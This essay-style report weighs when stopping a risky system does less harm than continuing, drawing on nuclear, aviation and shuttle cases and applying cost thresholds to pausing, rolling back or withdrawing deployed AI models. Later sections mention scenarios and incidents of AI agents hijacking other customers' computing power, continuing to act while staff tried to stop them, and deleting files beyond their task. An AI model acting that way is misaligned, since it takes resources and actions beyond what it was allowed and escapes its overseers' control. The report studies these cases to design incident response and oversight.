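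The estimate depended on its assumption about how pilots would respond to the fault. Two crews were known to have met it. One recovered, the day before the crash, with help from an off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, and the other lost the aircraft. The FAA could fairly answer that neither crew had known about the system and that its order corrected this, but it had not shown that knowing about the system would allow 99 crews in 100 to recover.

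The second crash of a 737 MAX, an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killed 157 people on 10 March 2019. China's regulator grounded the model the next day, and the European regulator followed on 12 March. That same day, the FAA said its review had found no basis for a grounding. It grounded the model on 13 March, after satellite data and evidence from the wreckage linked the two crashes. China's regulator had treated the similarity between the crashes as reason enough to stop flights until someone could explain them, whereas the FAA waited for evidence of a common cause. The FAA did not let American airlines fly the model again until November 2020.

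### The French reactors that stopped

In the autumn of 2021, during a ten-yearly inspection of one reactor at Civaux in western France, EDF found cracks near welds in the pipes that carry emergency cooling water. It checked the second reactor there and found similar cracks. On 15 December it announced that it would also shut down two reactors at Chooz, near the Belgian border. It had no evidence of cracks at Chooz, but the reactors there had the same design as those at Civaux.

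NRC staff had the same kind of evidence about Davis-Besse, whose six sister reactors had all cracked, but many of them felt they could not act on it. EDF decided the evidence was enough to act on, at the start of a winter when electricity was extremely expensive.

EDF's nuclear output fell from 361 terawatt-hours in 2021 to 279 in 2022, the lowest in more than 30 years. In September 2022 the company estimated that the shortfall would cut that year's core earnings by about €29 billion, and it later reported a net loss of €17.9 billion. The cracks do not account for all of this, because EDF was also catching up on maintenance postponed during the pandemic, and the government made it sell more of its power at a capped price. For part of that summer, more than half of France's 56 reactors were out of service. Twenty years earlier, after the damage at Davis-Besse, the US energy undersecretary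 Robert Card had said that stopping half the American reactors for six months "can't be done", Nuclear Engineering International reported.

Ownership may explain part of the difference. The French state held more than four-fifths of EDF and later bought the rest, so the company could survive a loss on this scale. FirstEnergy operated in a deregulated market, and the Inspector General noted that shareholders in such a market bore more of the cost of a forced shutdown than they once had.

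EDF later confirmed cracks at Chooz as well. In 2023 it reported a crack 23 millimetres deep in a pipe wall 27 millimetres thick at another plant, Penly. These findings make the decision look reasonable, but they do not show that any of the reactors would have had an accident if it had kept running.

### How the burden of proof changes sides

Better rules would not have helped much at Davis-Besse, where people had a sound rule but stopped applying it when it mattered. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Disaster by Design/Safety by Intent #53* reports that only 4 of the 51 recommendations from the NRC's own task force suggested looking at stricter requirements. Most concerned enforcing the requirements the NRC already had.

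Organisations kept operating partly because doubt is hard to defend. A senior NRC official told the Inspector General that it is difficult to build an argument on what you do not know. Litigation burdens the agency, so its staff like to be sure of winning before they act. People who want to stop are therefore pressed to turn their doubt into a prediction. They usually can't, and this is then taken as evidence of safety.

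The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how the shuttle programme had reached that point. Her book, introduced in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, calls the process the *normalisation of deviance*. The designers had not meant hot gas to reach the O-rings. When some boosters came back with scorched rings, engineers studied the damage, found a reason to think it tolerable, and cleared the next flight. After several rounds of this, scorched rings seemed normal and warnings about them seemed like nothing new. In Vaughan's account, nobody had to break a rule or knowingly risk the crew's lives. The Presidential Commission was harsher, concluding that managers at NASA and Thiokol had failed to recognise the fault, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as "an acceptable flight risk".

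Davis-Besse had a similar history. According to GAO, NRC inspectors had seen boric acid on the reactor vessel's lid and in clogged air monitors without becoming alarmed, and the plant had routinely restarted after outages with leaking valves. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, an NRC brochure, reports that the industry and the agency agreed in 1993 that serious corrosion of the lid was unlikely because someone would find a leaking nozzle first. An internal NRC memo the next year described the problem as not urgent, citing analyses in which a leak would take at least six to nine years to threaten the lid. That estimate amounted to a completion time, but nobody tracked how much of it had passed. FirstEnergy later concluded that its worst nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years.

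Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, offered a more general explanation in 1997. He described work as having three boundaries, beyond which the organisation goes bankrupt, staff have more work than they can bear, or an accident happens. Managers push away from the first boundary and tired workers push away from the second, so practice drifts towards the third. Staff notice the first two every day through budgets and long shifts, but the accident boundary is hard to see, particularly in a plant with several layers of protection, where a single lapse usually has no effect.

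FirstEnergy's treatment of the vessel head fits Rasmussen's model well. GAO found that for more than a decade the company put off a modification that would have let workers inspect and clean the head properly, mainly because of its cost. Workers instead had to reach it through small openings known as "mouse-holes". They stopped cleaning when the restart date came, whether or not they had removed all the acid. Each of these choices saved money or time, and none caused an immediate accident. However, the model predicts only the direction of drift, not how close an accident is, so an organisation that has never had one cannot use the model to tell whether it is in danger.

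After NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, the safety researcher David Woods used the term *sacrifice judgement* for a decision to give up output or schedule for a while because the risk may be higher than people think. Such decisions are hard to reward because a stop that prevents an accident looks the same afterwards as one prompted by a false or harmless alarm. A manager who stops is therefore certain to lose output or time and will probably never be able to prove she was right, while one who carries on will usually not have an accident. Woods argued that organisations must back the people who make these decisions, or they will run more risk than they intend.

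A senior NRC official told the Inspector General that the staff had considered the large cost to FirstEnergy of an ordered shutdown, "particularly if no cracking was found upon inspection". Safety researchers call the influence of revenue, schedule and competition on such decisions *production pressure*. NASA was under this pressure too, as it was trying to reach 24 shuttle flights a year.

### Cases chosen for their endings

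NRC chairman Meserve wrote that condemning the decision because of the hole in the lid was "Monday-morning quarterbacking". The inspection had confirmed his staff's forecast of the size and type of cracks in the nozzles, and the hole was a separate problem that nobody had known about. His objection applies to all these cases.

Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*. In an experiment published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had supposedly ended. When he asked how likely each possible ending had been, people gave a higher probability to the one they had heard, even when he told them to ignore it. Readers who already know about the hole are in the same position when they read about the second vote at the NRC.

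Meserve is right that the extra weeks did no harm, and hardly anyone would remember them if the lid had been sound. But some of the criticism doesn't depend on knowing about the corrosion. The staff relied on a dedicated operator without checking what FirstEnergy meant by the term, and they did not write down their analysis.

NRC officials also had a risk estimate that exceeded the limit in the agency's own guidance. GAO reports that the cracks added about 5 in 100,000 to the annual chance of core damage, and that the NRC would not generally approve a licence change that added more than 1 in 100,000. The officials replied that the situation was temporary and that they had accepted greater risks elsewhere. They also disputed having used that figure.

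For the seven weeks alone, the estimated risk of core damage was 1 in 200,000. GAO's consultants thought this was too low because it left out corrosion. But even if the true risk had been a hundred times greater, a regulator could have granted 2,000 such extensions and expected only one to end in core damage.

The corrosion also shows that a rule requiring proof of danger protects only against dangers somebody has already thought of, while requiring the operator to prove safety can uncover others. The staff asked whether one particular accident was likely, and as far as anyone can tell, they answered correctly. Had they required FirstEnergy to show that the lid was sound, the inspection would have found the hole in December, even though nobody suspected it.

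These cases don't show how often it is safe to carry on. The *Challenger* accident happened on the 25th shuttle flight, and the crews of the previous 24 had all come home. NRC officials told GAO that they used the process behind the Davis-Besse decision for about 1,500 licensing decisions a year, and few of those lead to an inquiry. Investigators who study only disasters will find overruled warnings and managers worried about money, but they might find the same in organisations where nothing went wrong. The EDF case is unrepresentative in a similar way, because it is famous for what it cost, and brief precautionary stops that find nothing seldom make the news.

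Research on how organisations affect nuclear safety was still incomplete at the time. J.N. Sorensen's survey for the NRC, *Safety Culture* (2002), was finished shortly before workers found the hole at Davis-Besse. It reported that evidence linking management and culture to safe operation was easier to find for chemical plants than for nuclear ones.

A fairer test would be to select decisions by the warning people had at the time, then check how each one turned out. The twelve plants that the NRC singled out in August 2001 come close to such a sample. The operators of ten either inspected by the deadline or agreed to shut down for an inspection. D.C. Cook Unit 2 in Michigan got a 19-day extension, which the Inspector General mentions only in passing, and Davis-Besse got six weeks. Only Davis-Besse turned out to have a hole through the steel of its lid. Twelve plants are far too few to give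 a reliable rate.

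## When does stopping do less harm than continuing?

Davis-Besse ran for its extra weeks without an accident, and EDF lost billions of euros by stopping reactors that might have run safely. Neither outcome shows whether the decision was right at the time. That depends on the probability *p* that the failure leads to harm if operation continues, the size *H* of that harm, and the size *S* of the harm from stopping.

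Suppose continuing has a probability *p* of causing harm *H*, and stopping causes harm *S* whether or not anything was wrong. Continuing then causes *p* × *H* of harm on average. If stopping prevents *H* completely, it does less harm than continuing when *p* × *H* is greater than *S*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *S*/*H*.

Weather forecasters recommend the same threshold to their customers. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the damage it would prevent, which the customer should take whenever the chance of bad weather exceeds 10 percent. They note that the loss can include human suffering, but someone has to quantify it.

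Pauker and Kassirer devised a medical version of this rule. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains that a doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + benefit/harm), where the benefit is what a sick patient gains from treatment and the harm is what a healthy patient suffers from it. Suppose stopping a deployment costs $20 million and prevents $1 billion of damage if the failure is real. Stopping then gains $980 million if the failure is real and loses $20 million if it is not, so the medical formula gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 49), or 2 percent. Dividing *S* ($20 million) by *H* ($1 billion) gives the same answer.

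These authors write about storms and blood clots, so using their threshold for an AI model is another argument by analogy.

### An alarm that is usually false

The following example uses invented figures. A company tests its misuse classifier once a month. The classifier has failed in 1 percent of months, and each failure causes $1 billion of harm if the service keeps running. The test detects 90 percent of failures, but it raises an alarm in 5 percent of the months when nothing is wrong. Finding the cause takes ten days, and keeping the service off costs $2 million a day, so a stop costs $20 million.

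Imagine 10,000 such months across many companies. The classifier fails in 100 of them, and the test detects 90 of those failures. In the other 9,900 months, the test raises 495 false alarms. Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, so the probability of a failure after an alarm is about 15 percent, well above the 2 percent threshold. Continuing after an alarm costs $154 million on average, compared with $20 million for stopping. The manager should therefore stop, although she will usually find that nothing was wrong.

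Companies that stop at every alarm stop 6.5 times on average for each real failure they catch. Those stops cost $130 million, including $110 million for the 5.5 that were needless. This policy is therefore worthwhile only if a failure would do more than $130 million of harm.

If a failure would do only $50 million of harm, the threshold rises to 40 percent. Continuing after an alarm then costs $7.7 million on average, which is less than stopping would cost, even though the classifier and the test are the same as before.

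*H* has to include harm to people outside the company. A company that would have to pay only $50 million of the $1 billion could count just that amount, set its threshold at 40 percent, and keep the service running. *H* is also an average, so it may be far from the harm in a typical case. If nine failures in ten do $10 million of damage and the tenth does $10 billion, the average is about $1 billion. Someone who had seen only $10 million failures would conclude that a $20 million stop could never be worth it.

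### Why decide before the alarm goes off?

Suppose the manager thinks a real failure is one-tenth as likely as it really is. After an alarm, she puts the probability at 1.5 percent, just under the threshold for stopping, so she continues. On average, continuing costs $134 million more than stopping.

She could make this mistake even if she were careful. If she believes that classifiers fail in one month out of 1,000, rather than one in 100, she gets 1.8 percent from the same arithmetic. A single company would need decades of monthly tests to tell those two rates apart.

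Experts in hazardous industries have made much larger errors. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide by British nuclear operators, describes one in a safety case, the documented argument that a plant is safe. The safety case's writer knew of two fires at the facility in the past ten years, but argued that new precautions would prevent any more. The writer then assumed a rate of one fire in 10,000 years, which was 1/2,000 of the recent rate.

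During an incident, production pressure is likely to bias the company's estimate of *p* in favour of continuing. Like a reactor's completion time, a fixed rule such as stopping at every alarm above a set level corrects for this, because the company estimates *p* beforehand and outsiders can check its figures.

Even Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar and prominent critic of precaution, accepts part of this argument. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he allows that a precautionary rule can be a practical remedy for short-sightedness and for the optimism that makes people ignore small risks. But he adds that people may also neglect the interests that such a rule would harm. When managers at an AI company discuss a stop, many people will defend revenue, but users who depend on the service probably won't be there.

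A fixed rule also prevents the manager from using what she knows about a particular alarm. Suppose she can recognise half of the false alarms. Over the 585 alarms, she would avoid about 248 needless stops and save nearly $5 billion. But each real failure she dismisses costs $980 million more than a stop. If she dismisses more than five of the 90 real failures, the company would do better with the fixed rule.

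If a failure would cause only $50 million in harm, dismissing a real one costs $30 million more than stopping. The decision-maker could then dismiss all 90 real failures and still save the company money. The case for taking the decision away from her therefore depends on the harm being large compared with the cost of a stop.

People sometimes depart from the threshold for reasons other than bias. Doctors often treat patients at probabilities far from the calculated threshold, and Djulbegovic and colleagues offer several explanations. Some doctors may reason badly, but in other cases the model does not fit the disease, or the patient gives side effects more weight than the formula does. A manager who keeps a service running may likewise be giving more weight to its users.

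### What a one-day pause is worth

So far the manager has had two options, to keep the service running or to switch it off for ten days. She could also switch it off for one day and then decide again.

Economists worked out the value of this kind of delay by studying land. Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published it independently the same year. For example, a landowner can develop a valley now or leave it alone and choose later. Development is permanent, and nobody will know how much the untouched valley is worth until the next period.

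Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the value of waiting as the difference between two averages. If *D* and *P* are the later benefits of developing and preserving, and E means the average over possible futures, then

option value = E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*]).

The left-hand term is the benefit the owner can expect if he chooses after learning which benefit is larger. The right-hand term is the benefit he can expect if he must choose using only the averages. The difference is never negative, because extra information can't make his best choice worse.

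Suppose development will be worth 100 and preservation either 180 or nothing, with equal probability. Preservation averages 90, so an owner who has to choose now would develop and get 100. If he waits, half the time he will learn that preservation is worth 180, and otherwise he can still develop and get 100, so waiting averages 140. He should wait unless developing immediately would earn him more than 40 in the meantime.

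Keeping a doubtful model in service resembles development when the harm is permanent. Nobody can recall instructions for a weapon once a user has them. The manager who puts the probability of failure at 1.5 percent would continue, because by her figures continuing costs $15 million on average and a ten-day stop costs $20 million. But suppose one day of testing, at a cost of $2 million, would settle whether the classifier has failed. She would pay another $18 million for the remaining nine days only in the 1.5 percent of cases where the failure is real, so the average cost would be about $2.3 million.

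So she should pause for a day even if she underestimates the probability tenfold, because the threshold for a one-day pause is about 0.2 percent, a tenth of the threshold for a full stop. At the true probability of 15 percent, the one-day pause costs $4.8 million on average. That is less than the cost of continuing, even if only $50 million is at stake, in which case a full stop would be a mistake.

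An imperfect test can still be worth waiting for. If it missed one real failure in ten, the manager's average cost would rise from $2.3 million to $3.7 million, still far below $15 million. But as Fisher points out, waiting is valuable only if the decision-maker gains information and is still free to act on it. If the engineers learn nothing by the next day, the company has spent $2 million and the manager faces the same choice.

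In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer calculated two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the lower one the doctor should withhold treatment, above the higher one she should treat at once, and in between she should test first. Medical tests carry risks of their own, so a very unlikely disease does not justify one. Pausing a service also does harm, so a company should not pause for every odd reading.

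The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on economic policy, notes that the costs of a protective measure can also be irreversible. If a hospital loses an AI tool during an emergency, patients may suffer harm that restoring the tool later cannot undo. When stopping and continuing can both do permanent damage, the benefit of waiting to learn more no longer clearly favours a pause.

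The 1974 result covers all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to switch off a service. Economists disagree about choices of degree, such as how many users to keep. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, discuss a firm that buys machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. Earlier work suggested that expecting to learn the price could lead the firm to spend more on machines. Narain et al. reply that the preference for keeping options open holds widely and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. This debate is about factories and land, and it does not establish how far an AI company should restrict a model while it investigates.

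Sunstein has turned this idea into a legal principle. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) argues that regulators who lack information about an irreversible harm should pay for the option to prevent it later. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while learning more. Keeping the option open requires switching off a deployed model, whereas an untouched valley only has to be left alone.

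### Stopping does harm too

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objects to precaution mainly because there are risks on every side. He attacks a strong version of the precautionary principle, under which governments must regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Testing new medicines for longer protects patients from bad drugs but delays good ones, and banning nuclear power may mean burning more coal. He rejects the principle because, applied consistently, it forbids both regulating and failing to regulate, and so gives no direction at all.

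Spending money on safety may cause deaths, since richer people tend to be healthier. Sunstein cites estimates of one death for every $7 million to $50 million that regulation costs, including a careful study that found one for every $15 million, though he does not endorse any of them. If lost revenue had the same effect, which is doubtful, stopping a deployment at a loss of $20 million would cause more than one death by the $15 million estimate.

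His objection also applies to the conservative decision rule. If nobody can show that either running or stopping is safe, the burden of proof alone cannot decide between them. Nuclear reactors come close to this situation, because they still need cooling and electricity after they shut down.

The Center for Progressive Reform, an American advocacy group, replies in *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* that the risks on the two sides are often far from equal. Its example is saving energy instead of drilling for oil at sea, which avoids a possible catastrophe without creating another. This answers the claim of paralysis when one risk is much larger, but showing that it is larger requires estimating the harm from stopping as well as the harm from continuing. Sunstein, who accepts that unlikely catastrophes deserve careful attention, also wants regulators to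 weigh all the risks against each other. The stopping threshold does this, as long as *S* includes harm to people as well as lost revenue.

For an AI model, *S* could include the work of security teams who use it to find and fix weaknesses in their networks. If attackers have other tools and defenders do not, stopping the model may help the attackers. Sunstein describes a similar conflict over naval exercises, in which suspending them would protect marine mammals but might leave the navy less prepared.

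A restriction can avoid some of this harm. Suppose the company could limit the service to customers whose identity it has checked, including the security teams. This costs $5 million and prevents 90 percent of the $1 billion harm. The restriction is the cheapest of the three choices when *p* is between about 0.6 and 15 percent. Above 15 percent, preventing the last tenth of the harm justifies the extra $15 million for a full stop. After an alarm in the original example, the restriction and the full stop cost almost the same.

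Stopping may also prevent only part of the harm, because attackers already have what they wanted or can move to a competitor that has not stopped. Djulbegovic and colleagues allow for imperfect treatments by dividing the medical threshold by the share of the harm that treatment prevents. If a stop prevents half the harm, the threshold doubles from 2 to 4 percent. If it prevents only a tenth, it rises to 20 percent, and the manager should keep the service running despite the alarm.

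### Staff who no longer believe the alarm

In the example, 85 percent of the alarms are false. Stopping is still the better choice by the arithmetic, but that assumes people will keep obeying an alarm that is usually wrong.

Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, examine this problem for weather warnings, starting with Aesop's fable. In their version, each alarm costs six villagers an hour's work, worth $60 in total, to protect three sheep worth $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf exceeds 10 percent. Up to nine in ten of his alarms could then be false, but the villagers stop coming after two or three false alarms.

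The model then assumes that people obey more often when warnings are more reliable. If precautions cost 1 percent of the possible loss and everyone obeys, the forecaster should warn when the probability of the event reaches 1 percent. If the public is somewhat impatient with false alarms, the best threshold can rise to about 30 percent, and using it can more than halve the average cost. For rare events and a very impatient public, however, the improvement is less than 5 percent. According to the paper, the real relationship between false alarms and obedience is poorly understood, so the model shows how the effect could work but not how large it is in practice.

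The same thing could happen with the classifier test. Suppose the company could switch to a less sensitive test that detects 80 percent of real failures instead of 90, but raises false alarms in only 1 percent of sound months instead of 5. The table gives the total cost of stops and harm over the 10,000 months. In the right-hand column, staff obey half of the more sensitive test's alarms and nine in ten of the less sensitive test's. These figures are invented too.

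| Test | Staff obey every alarm | Staff ignore some alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | $21.7 billion | $60.9 billion |
| Less sensitive | $23.6 billion | $31.2 billion |

The sensitive test is slightly better if staff always obey it, but once they begin to ignore it, it does nearly twice as much harm as the other test. A written rule does not solve this problem, because staff tired of false alarms can change the alarm level or find reasons the rule does not apply. Shorter pauses reduce the harm from each false alarm, but not the number of false alarms. Companies therefore need to record how often their alarms are false and improve the tests, as well as telling staff to obey the alarms.

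### Caution added to caution

The people who write the rule may also exaggerate the risk. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum warns that excessive conservatism is relatively common in safety cases and can make a plant less safe. An analyst who overstates each of three inputs tenfold to be cautious, then multiplies them, may not notice that the result is 1,000 times too high.

The guide describes a plant where fuel moved along a ramp. Analysts overestimated the radiation from the fuel, so the plant installed an interlock to keep the door shut whenever fuel was present. When staff tested it with real fuel, the door still opened because the radiation was too low to trigger the interlock or be a concern. This mistake mainly wasted money and credibility. In other cases, unnecessary inspections can expose maintenance workers to radiation, or an elaborate safety case can delay the removal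 of hazardous material.

Small exaggerations could also distort the decision about the classifier. With $50 million at stake, the average harm from continuing after an alarm is $7.7 million, so stopping is a mistake if it costs $20 million. If one cautious analyst doubles the probability and another doubles the harm, which each may consider a modest safety margin, the estimate rises to $31 million and the company stops.

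The guide recommends making the overall result conservative rather than every input, and stating where the margins are. For example, a company could use its best estimates of *p*, *H* and *S*, then stop at 1 percent instead of 2. Anyone reviewing the rule could then see how much caution it included and argue about that one number.

Kee and Johnson (2016), in *Review of PRA in Regulated Power Reactor Applications*, report an industry consensus that official methods for assessing fire risk substantially overestimate it. They attribute this partly to assumptions that fires start more often and spread further than they really do. Nuclear operators have a financial interest in this view, since less conservative assumptions usually mean less equipment and fewer shutdowns.

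Their paper also contains some evidence that fixed deadlines cause fewer avoidable shutdowns at American plants than complaints might imply. They searched the NRC's event reports for production losses caused by technical specifications. Of the 32 records they found, only two involved shutdowns that a calculated completion time might have avoided. The other stops were not necessarily needed, since many involved leaks of reactor coolant, which the calculated method does not cover. The count also leaves out any harm from rushed repairs.

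### When the rule loses

With $1 billion at stake, stopping at every alarm does less harm than continuing unless any one of the original figures is wrong by a factor of about eight or nine. Stopping does more harm if a stop costs more than $154 million or prevents less than 13 percent of the harm, if the test raises false alarms in more than about 45 percent of the months when the safeguard is working, or if real failures occur less often than about once in 880 months.

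Several smaller errors can together have the same effect. Suppose a stop does twice as much harm as expected and prevents half as much, and real failures are half as common as expected. The probability of failure after an alarm is then 8.3 percent and the threshold for stopping is 8 percent, so stopping and continuing are almost equally harmful. A company that is unsure of all these figures cannot be confident that a ten-day stop is right, although a one-day pause may still be worthwhile if the company can expect to learn something from it.

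The rule is a poor choice for a safeguard against minor harm that the company can easily undo. If a filter for rude language in a shopping assistant begins to fail, the company can apologise and fix it while the assistant keeps running. The rule is also a poor choice when users, such as a hospital, depend on a service from hour to hour and the company has not prepared a fallback. Switching the model off may then be more dangerous than leaving it running, and the manager needs evidence that a fallback works before she can call it a safe state.

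## How would the rule work for a deployed AI model?

The manager with the doubtful classifier has no equivalent of a reactor's technical specifications to consult. To write one, her company would have to decide in advance which responses she can order and what counts as a safe state for a software service.

### From blocking one account to withdrawing the model

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) drew up an early list of such responses in *Deployment Corrections*. They assume that customers reach the model through the developer's own systems, so the developer can change what each customer gets. The table lists the responses roughly from mild to strong and adds a weakness of each.

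| Response | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limit users | Block accounts that misuse the model, or serve only approved customers | An attacker can take over an approved account |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | One answer may be enough to do harm |
| Limit functions or tools | Filter the answers, or stop the model from browsing the web | Whatever still works may be dangerous |
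| Roll back | Return customers to the previous model | The previous model may have the same flaw |
| Withdraw | Take the model off the market and, if necessary, cut the power or destroy it | Customers lose a service they may depend on |

A developer can combine these responses. In one invented scenario, unknown people use a network of AI *agents*, models that carry out tasks with software tools, to steal trade secrets about computer chips. For several months, the developer caps prompts per hour for everyone except pre-approved customers, such as emergency services. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to have narrow measures like this so that they will act early, as a precaution. The arithmetic of the one-day pause supports this, because a less disruptive response is worth taking at a much lower probability of failure.

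"Deployment Corrections" divides incident response into four stages, adapted from an American government guide to computer security incidents. During *preparation*, the developer works out how its model could cause a catastrophe, sets thresholds for responding, agrees fallbacks with customers and writes down who decides what. During *monitoring and analysis*, staff regularly test the deployed model, watch how people use it, and separate real incidents from false alarms and harmless activity such as authorised tests. During *execution*, they contain the damage, perhaps by disabling an account, move critical customers to their fallbacks, and then repair the cause, which may require changing the model. During *recovery and follow-up*, they test the repair, decide whether to restore the service, and find out why earlier checks missed the problem. The standard for restoring a model that has shown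 it can cause a catastrophe should be extremely high, and outsiders should ideally help test it.

This framework does not consistently place the burden of proof on those who want to continue. Its sample threshold for biological weapons requires demonstrable evidence that someone is using the model to design a dangerous pathogen, or using similar methods to design a harmless organism. Execution starts only after analysts confirm that an alert is real. A filter that silently stopped working might never produce that evidence.

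In another, more conservative scenario, a model starts giving answers unrelated to the questions. When customers mark 3 percent of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic limit cuts off everyone except essential users. The leader of the response team then shuts the model down, partly because nobody knows the cause. She acts on her own authority because the executives are asleep.

Later work has mostly refined this scheme. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeats the range of responses and adds that they depend on continuous logging and monitoring. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still describes AI incident response as fragmented and sometimes improvised, and calls for standard procedures that companies have tested in exercises.

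Agents make the task harder because stopping one may also mean undoing its actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends that people be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point. If an agent has escaped control altogether, containment comes first. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), responders must end the system's ability to operate freely before recovery begins, but they need not destroy it at that stage.

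### What is the safe state of an AI service?

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system in a "safe state". Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that the Act does not specify what counts as a safe state.

Some machines can be made safe by switching them off. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. A moving driverless vehicle may instead have to slow down gradually and send warning signals. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) applies the same principle to walking robots, which can fall over if they lose power. After a fault, the robot should reach a position where the remaining risk is limited and acceptable.

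Sometimes a system cannot reach a safe state. Car engineers use the term *minimal risk condition* for the state a vehicle reaches when its safety mechanism responds to a fault. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) cites a distinction between this condition and a safe state, because the risk may still be higher than people accept. Stopping in the fast lane of a motorway may be the least risky option available to a car, but the car is not safe there. Likewise, switching off a hospital's AI tool during an emergency may be the developer's least risky option, but it does not produce a safe state.

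Engineers also distinguish systems by how much they still do after a fault. A *fail-safe* system stops working and enters a state that is safe in its setting, a *fail-degraded* system continues with reduced performance, and a *fail-operational* system keeps working. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) documents that usage varies, but the terms help to describe AI services. A tool that drafts marketing emails can be fail-safe because its users can write their own emails for a day. The hospital needs at least a degraded service, or people who can take over the work.

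A weaker model can provide that degraded service. Perez reports that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, classifiers diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model. Anthropic did this in normal operation, but a company could also send all its traffic to such a model when it doubts a classifier.

An AI service is in a safe state when the company can show that both the risk from whatever is still running and the harm to people who have lost some or all of the service are acceptable. Because users have different needs, one deployment may require several safe states at once.

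For an agent, reaching a safe state can take several steps. Perez contrasts an escalator, which anyone can stop with a button, with a chemical plant, where an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent. Suppose an agent is halfway through moving customer records from one database to another. If the company stops it after it deletes a record from the old database but before it copies that record to the new one, the record is lost. The agent should finish the record it is working on, and then a person can decide whether to complete the move or reverse it.

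### When the older version does not help

Rolling back to an earlier version is often the quickest response, and the company already has experience running that version. But the older model may have the same flaw. In the scenario with the unrelated answers, staff discover that the model had been hijacking other customers' requests to get more computing power for its own task. They refuse to replace it with an earlier model until they have checked whether that model could do the same.

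A rollback also requires control over the model. Anyone with suitable computers and the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, can run it. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot restrict or recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues also imagine a leak at one company affecting another. People use the leaked model to write attacks on a rival's model faster than the rival can repair its filters. The rival considers keeping its service open to approved customers, but concludes that attackers could use the leaked model to break into those accounts, so it withdraws its own model completely.

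Replacing an agent's model does not undo what the agent has already done. The agent may have scheduled tasks and sent instructions that other systems will still carry out. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), an Australian telecommunications company's bot sent out field technicians by mistake and kept doing so while staff tried to stop it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends tracking all work that an agent has started or passed to other agents, so that overseers can stop all of it.

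Undoing the completed work is harder still. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the person or agent restoring it already has permission to do so, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A backup helps only with the first condition, so it cannot reverse the leak of a document that outsiders have already read.

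Their experiments also show that restoring a file can destroy other people's work. An agent edited a text file, and in some trials someone else then edited it before the researchers restored the original from a saved copy. Every restoration returned the file to its starting state, erasing any later edit. Merging the versions instead kept the other person's work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved. These were small tests on artificial files, but in many workplaces several people and agents edit the same document within an hour.

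An agent with a memory is also difficult to roll back. If it has stored a false instruction and used it to write new procedures, deleting the instruction leaves the procedures in place. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that anyone who claims to have repaired such a system must identify what the faulty item influenced and test whether that influence is gone. The developer may not be able to do this alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assigns the job of undoing an agent's effects to whoever controls the environment it works in, often the customer.

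Customers may also have built products that will not work with the older model. For example, an application that sends 200-page contracts will fail if the previous model can read only 50 pages. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products relied on them. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate longer to withdraw a model once many other businesses rely on it.

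### Why test a fallback beforehand?

A nuclear plant tests its emergency generators every month because it will need them when something else has already failed. An AI company needs to test its fallback for the same reason, and written instructions are no substitute for a test. When Waghmare and Sufi tried the documented way to undo a saved change in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, it did not fully restore the earlier state if someone had been in the middle of merging two versions.

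People also disagree about what they can undo. In the same study, a reviewer rated 148 actions that agents can take with software tools, and his ratings matched a draft registry in only 75 cases. In 67 of the others, he rated the action harder to reverse than the registry did. He was one of the paper's two authors and mostly approved ratings that an AI had suggested, so the figures do not show which ratings were right. But they suggest that a company should not rely on one person's opinion that an action is reversible.

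Sometimes the agent destroys the fallback. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes a user's Google Antigravity agent that deleted an entire section of the hard drive while clearing temporary files for one project. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. A backup that the agent had no permission to delete would have been a better fallback than the recycle bin.

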